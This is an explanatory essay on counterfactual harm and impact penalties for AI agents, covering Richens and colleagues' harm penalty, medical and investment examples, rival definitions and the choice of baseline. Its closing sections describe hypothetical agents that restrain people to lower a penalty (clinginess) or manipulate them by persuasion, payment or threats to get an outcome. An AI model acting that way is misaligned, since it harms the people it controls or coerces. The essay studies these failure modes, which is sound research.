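Comparing average outcomes can miss a difference that doctors care about. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

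Their definition compares the patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action ā, here no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum is over the possible outcomes y\* of the default action. Here a is the action taken, x the context, such as the patient's medical history, y the actual outcome, and U the patient's utility. The probability comes from Pearl's three-step procedure. The maximum means that only losses count. To find the expected harm before acting, we average h over the possible outcomes.

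Richens and colleagues model the patients with three independent factors. Half of them are robust and recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only for patients who are resistant and not robust, and they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic, and half of these patients are robust. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harms are:

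| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm, same draw | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm, fresh draw | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row multiplies the death rate under each option by the survival rate of untreated patients, as if each patient's outcome under that option were independent of their outcome without treatment. Richens and colleagues describe this independence as a standard assumption in clinical trials. Under this assumption, the two treatments appear equally harmful, and leaving patients untreated appears harmful even when compared with itself.

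An agent can take harm into account by maximising U − λh, where λ sets its aversion to harm. This objective resembles the penalised reward in an impact measure, but the designer has to supply the person's utility function, which impact measures are meant to work without.

Richens and colleagues also apply the penalty to an assistant that manages an investment for Alice. Her return is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return $80. An agent that penalises variance never adds the $10. It enlarges the investment if the weight on variance is low, and cancels it if the weight is high. An agent that penalises harm never cancels, and it adds the $10 once λ is above about 12. This result also depends on using the same market draw for the actual and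 counterfactual returns. With a fresh draw, adding the $10 would seem to cause an expected harm of about $52.

### What outcomes alone cannot teach

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it is the expected value of some function of the action, the context and the actual outcome. Ordinary reward is a factual objective. They call an action "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

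Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that a strictly harmful policy is among the best by that objective, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that, for the default action and at least two others, the person's preferences depend to some extent on the outcome and not just on the action.

Suppose, for example, that a designer tries to discourage treatment 2 by subtracting extra reward for deaths that follow it. Then the population changes, so that treatment 2 kills only people who would have died anyway, while treatment 1 kills one patient in ten who would have recovered untreated. If both treatments still have a recovery rate of 80%, the agent's data look the same as before, so the agent keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

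The theorem shows that such a change exists but doesn't show that it is likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that the harm penalty never favours a strictly harmful action in any environment, provided the agent calculates harm with the correct causal model. In the example, an agent with the penalty would make the same mistake unless it learned about the change from something other than recovery rates.

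### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a model of the drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose, and the default is a dose of zero. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. They also found that lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the average benefit would halve the expected harm, and that losing 2% could reduce it by 90%.

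These percentages make the gain look larger than it is. With the parameters printed in the paper, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why λ has to be so large to affect the dose. The utility also includes only symptoms, so it leaves out side effects, which are a common reason to prefer a lower dose. The experiment shows that the method can be used with a realistic model, but not that patients would be noticeably better off.

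### The choice of default

The harm depends on which action is the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm under this definition. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them counts as causing no harm, even when the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness.

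Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless or morally preferable. Compared with no treatment, the prescription did cause harm. If Alice doesn't give Bob golf clubs, she normally just fails to benefit him. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question.

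Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead. An action harms someone if it causes them to fall below that level when an alternative could have left them better off. This also requires choosing the default. They suggest that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where people expect to tip, but not in European countries where they don't. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about.

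Their definition also considers every alternative action. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because some of the patients who die would have lived with treatment 2. In the three-factor model, 16% of patients would die under treatment 1 but survive under some alternative, and the figure is the same for treatment 2, so comparing with the best alternative does not distinguish the two treatments.

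### What a trial leaves open

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If a trial showed that 20% of treated patients die and 50% of untreated patients survive, the expected harm could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that observational data can't determine counterfactual harm without further assumptions, though some assumptions make it possible to estimate or bound its average.

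*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes such an assumption explicit. In one version, its harm rate, the proportion of people who would do worse under action a than under the reference action a′, is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the two actions, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ is how closely a person's two outcomes go together, and setting it to 0 gives a fresh draw. Suppose a is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, but only about 1% if ρ is 0.9. No amount of data on outcomes reveals ρ, so the paper recommends testing a range of values.

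Knowing what an agent itself assumes would also help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an observer can approximately infer an AI's beliefs about the harm of its decisions from its behaviour, because the behaviour limits what those beliefs can be.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, would rather compare average utilities, which a trial can estimate. They give a hypothetical example with three options for treating tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a complete cure without side effects (6):

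| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 have a latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have a highly resistant infection (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have a less resistant infection (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients. So a doctor who switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed could end up with a treatment that harms more patients than it helps, compared with the one the doctor started with.

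This is a good objection to counting how many people are harmed while changing the default for each comparison. It doesn't apply to the penalty of Richens and colleagues, because their expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility. An agent with that penalty would switch from its current treatment only if average utility rose by enough to outweigh the harm, so a series of switches could never lead it back to the treatment it started with. Average utility alone avoids assumptions about individual patients, but it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

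### When other people respond

A designer who changes the robot's action in the baseline has to decide what else may change with it. This is easier for the coin than for other people, because the coin doesn't depend on the robot. Since people respond to the robot, the designer has to choose whether to let their responses change too.

Suppose the robot empties the office bins every evening, and the staff empty any bin they find full. If the robot had done nothing this evening, there are at least three possible baselines:

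- Actions fixed: the staff do exactly what they actually did, which was to walk past the bins. The bins stay full.
- Policies fixed: the staff follow the same rule as before. They find the bins full and empty them.
- Policies free to change: the staff stop relying on the robot and hire a cleaner.

In the notation of causal models, keeping people's policies fixed is the intervention do(A = ∅), where A is the robot's action. The equation for people's actions, H, stays in place and gives a new result. Keeping their actions fixed means also setting H to h, what they actually did, which gives do(A = ∅, H = h). The third baseline requires another variable for how people choose their policies.

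The further intervention can violate independent fixability by creating an impossible combination. Suppose the robot moves a vase from a high shelf to a desk, and a colleague picks it up and smashes it. If the robot had left the vase on the shelf, she couldn't have picked it up from the desk. We can keep her action fixed only if we describe it more loosely, for example as an arm movement that would have missed the vase.

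Richens and colleagues face the same choice in an example where Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, which Eve would otherwise have stolen a moment later. If the comparison holds Eve's policy fixed, Bob loses his clubs either way, so Alice causes no harm. If it instead holds fixed that Eve did not steal them, Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues prefer the second answer and call this kind of harm path-specific, because it leaves out Alice's effect through Eve.

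But Richens and colleagues don't always leave out the effects an action has through other people's behavior. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him to spare him. The same equations describe both cases, but Richens and colleagues count Eve's response only in the second, where Alice acted in order to prevent it. So the causal model alone isn't enough to decide whether to hold another person's action fixed.

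Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets the modeller adjust the result, and ask for a principled way to choose. Their own definition lets any variables be held at their actual values, which Richens and colleagues argue is too permissive. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would have fired if the officer had attempted a rescue, and another fires because the officer doesn't, killing the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harmful. But the snipers' policies guarantee that one of them fires whatever the officer does.

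### Clinginess

If an agent's penalty includes what other people do, the agent has a reason to control them, a problem known as clinginess. The starting-state baseline creates this problem, as in the sushi restaurant, and the inaction baseline can too. Suppose an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. In the inaction baseline nobody is left alive, so everything people do afterwards is a deviation, and the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping them.

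One proposed solution is meant to penalise the agent only for effects it is responsible for. It starts with the simplest case, where everyone acts once. We can then compare what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it does nothing, keeping people's actions the same in both cases.

If people act repeatedly, they may change their behaviour after seeing what the agent does. The baseline then has people behave as if they had watched the agent carry out its plan, although the agent does nothing. This works as long as the agent's actions don't change which options people have. It fails for the colleague who smashes the vase, because in the baseline the vase is out of her reach. The vase therefore stays intact in the baseline, and the measure penalises the agent for her decision.

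The general version therefore goes through the plan one step at a time. At each step, it compares two simulations:

1. The agent follows its plan up to and including this step, then does nothing.
2. The agent follows its plan up to the step before, then does nothing.

An effect counts against the agent if it occurs only in the first simulation and also occurs, at the same time, when the agent carries out the whole plan. The second condition matters if the agent pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. Stopping halfway would break the vase, but completing the plan doesn't, so the breakage doesn't count against the agent.

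This method avoids penalizing the agent for what people do next only if the simulations leave out their responses to the agent's latest step. For example, people, like the agent, could stop acting in both simulations. The colleague then doesn't smash the vase in either one, and the agent is penalized only for moving it. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people. But the method assumes that the agent can predict effects perfectly, including those that appear long after it stops.

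### Acting through people

The main objection is that an agent that isn't penalised for people's reactions can use those reactions to get what it wants. A robot that wants the vase broken could get the colleague to break it by persuading, paying or threatening her. The proposal's defence is that this is true, but there may be a fundamental trade-off: an agent has a reason to restrain people if their reactions count against it, and to manipulate them if they don't.

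Counting reactions might not lead an agent to restrain people. Preventing everyone from acting is also a large effect, so a penalty that included it might encourage the agent to avoid influencing people. But that effect is hard to measure. If the baseline is a world where people act as they would have without the agent, every later difference in their behaviour adds to the penalty, and the agent again has a reason to steer them back towards what they would have done.

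The trade-off may instead be between manipulation and offsetting. Once the agent has influenced someone, the stepwise baseline includes that person's later actions, so they no longer count as the agent's impact. The inaction baseline still counts them, but it brings back offsetting. Combining the two might do better, though nobody in that exchange had worked out how.

Another suggestion is to divide responsibility using something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much each participant adds over every order in which they could join. If the vase breaks only when the robot moves it and the colleague smashes it, each is responsible for half the damage. The division is the same if the robot threatens her into smashing a vase she would otherwise have left alone, because the damage again requires both of them. To treat a threat differently from an innocent act that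 someone happens to respond to, the designer has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable.
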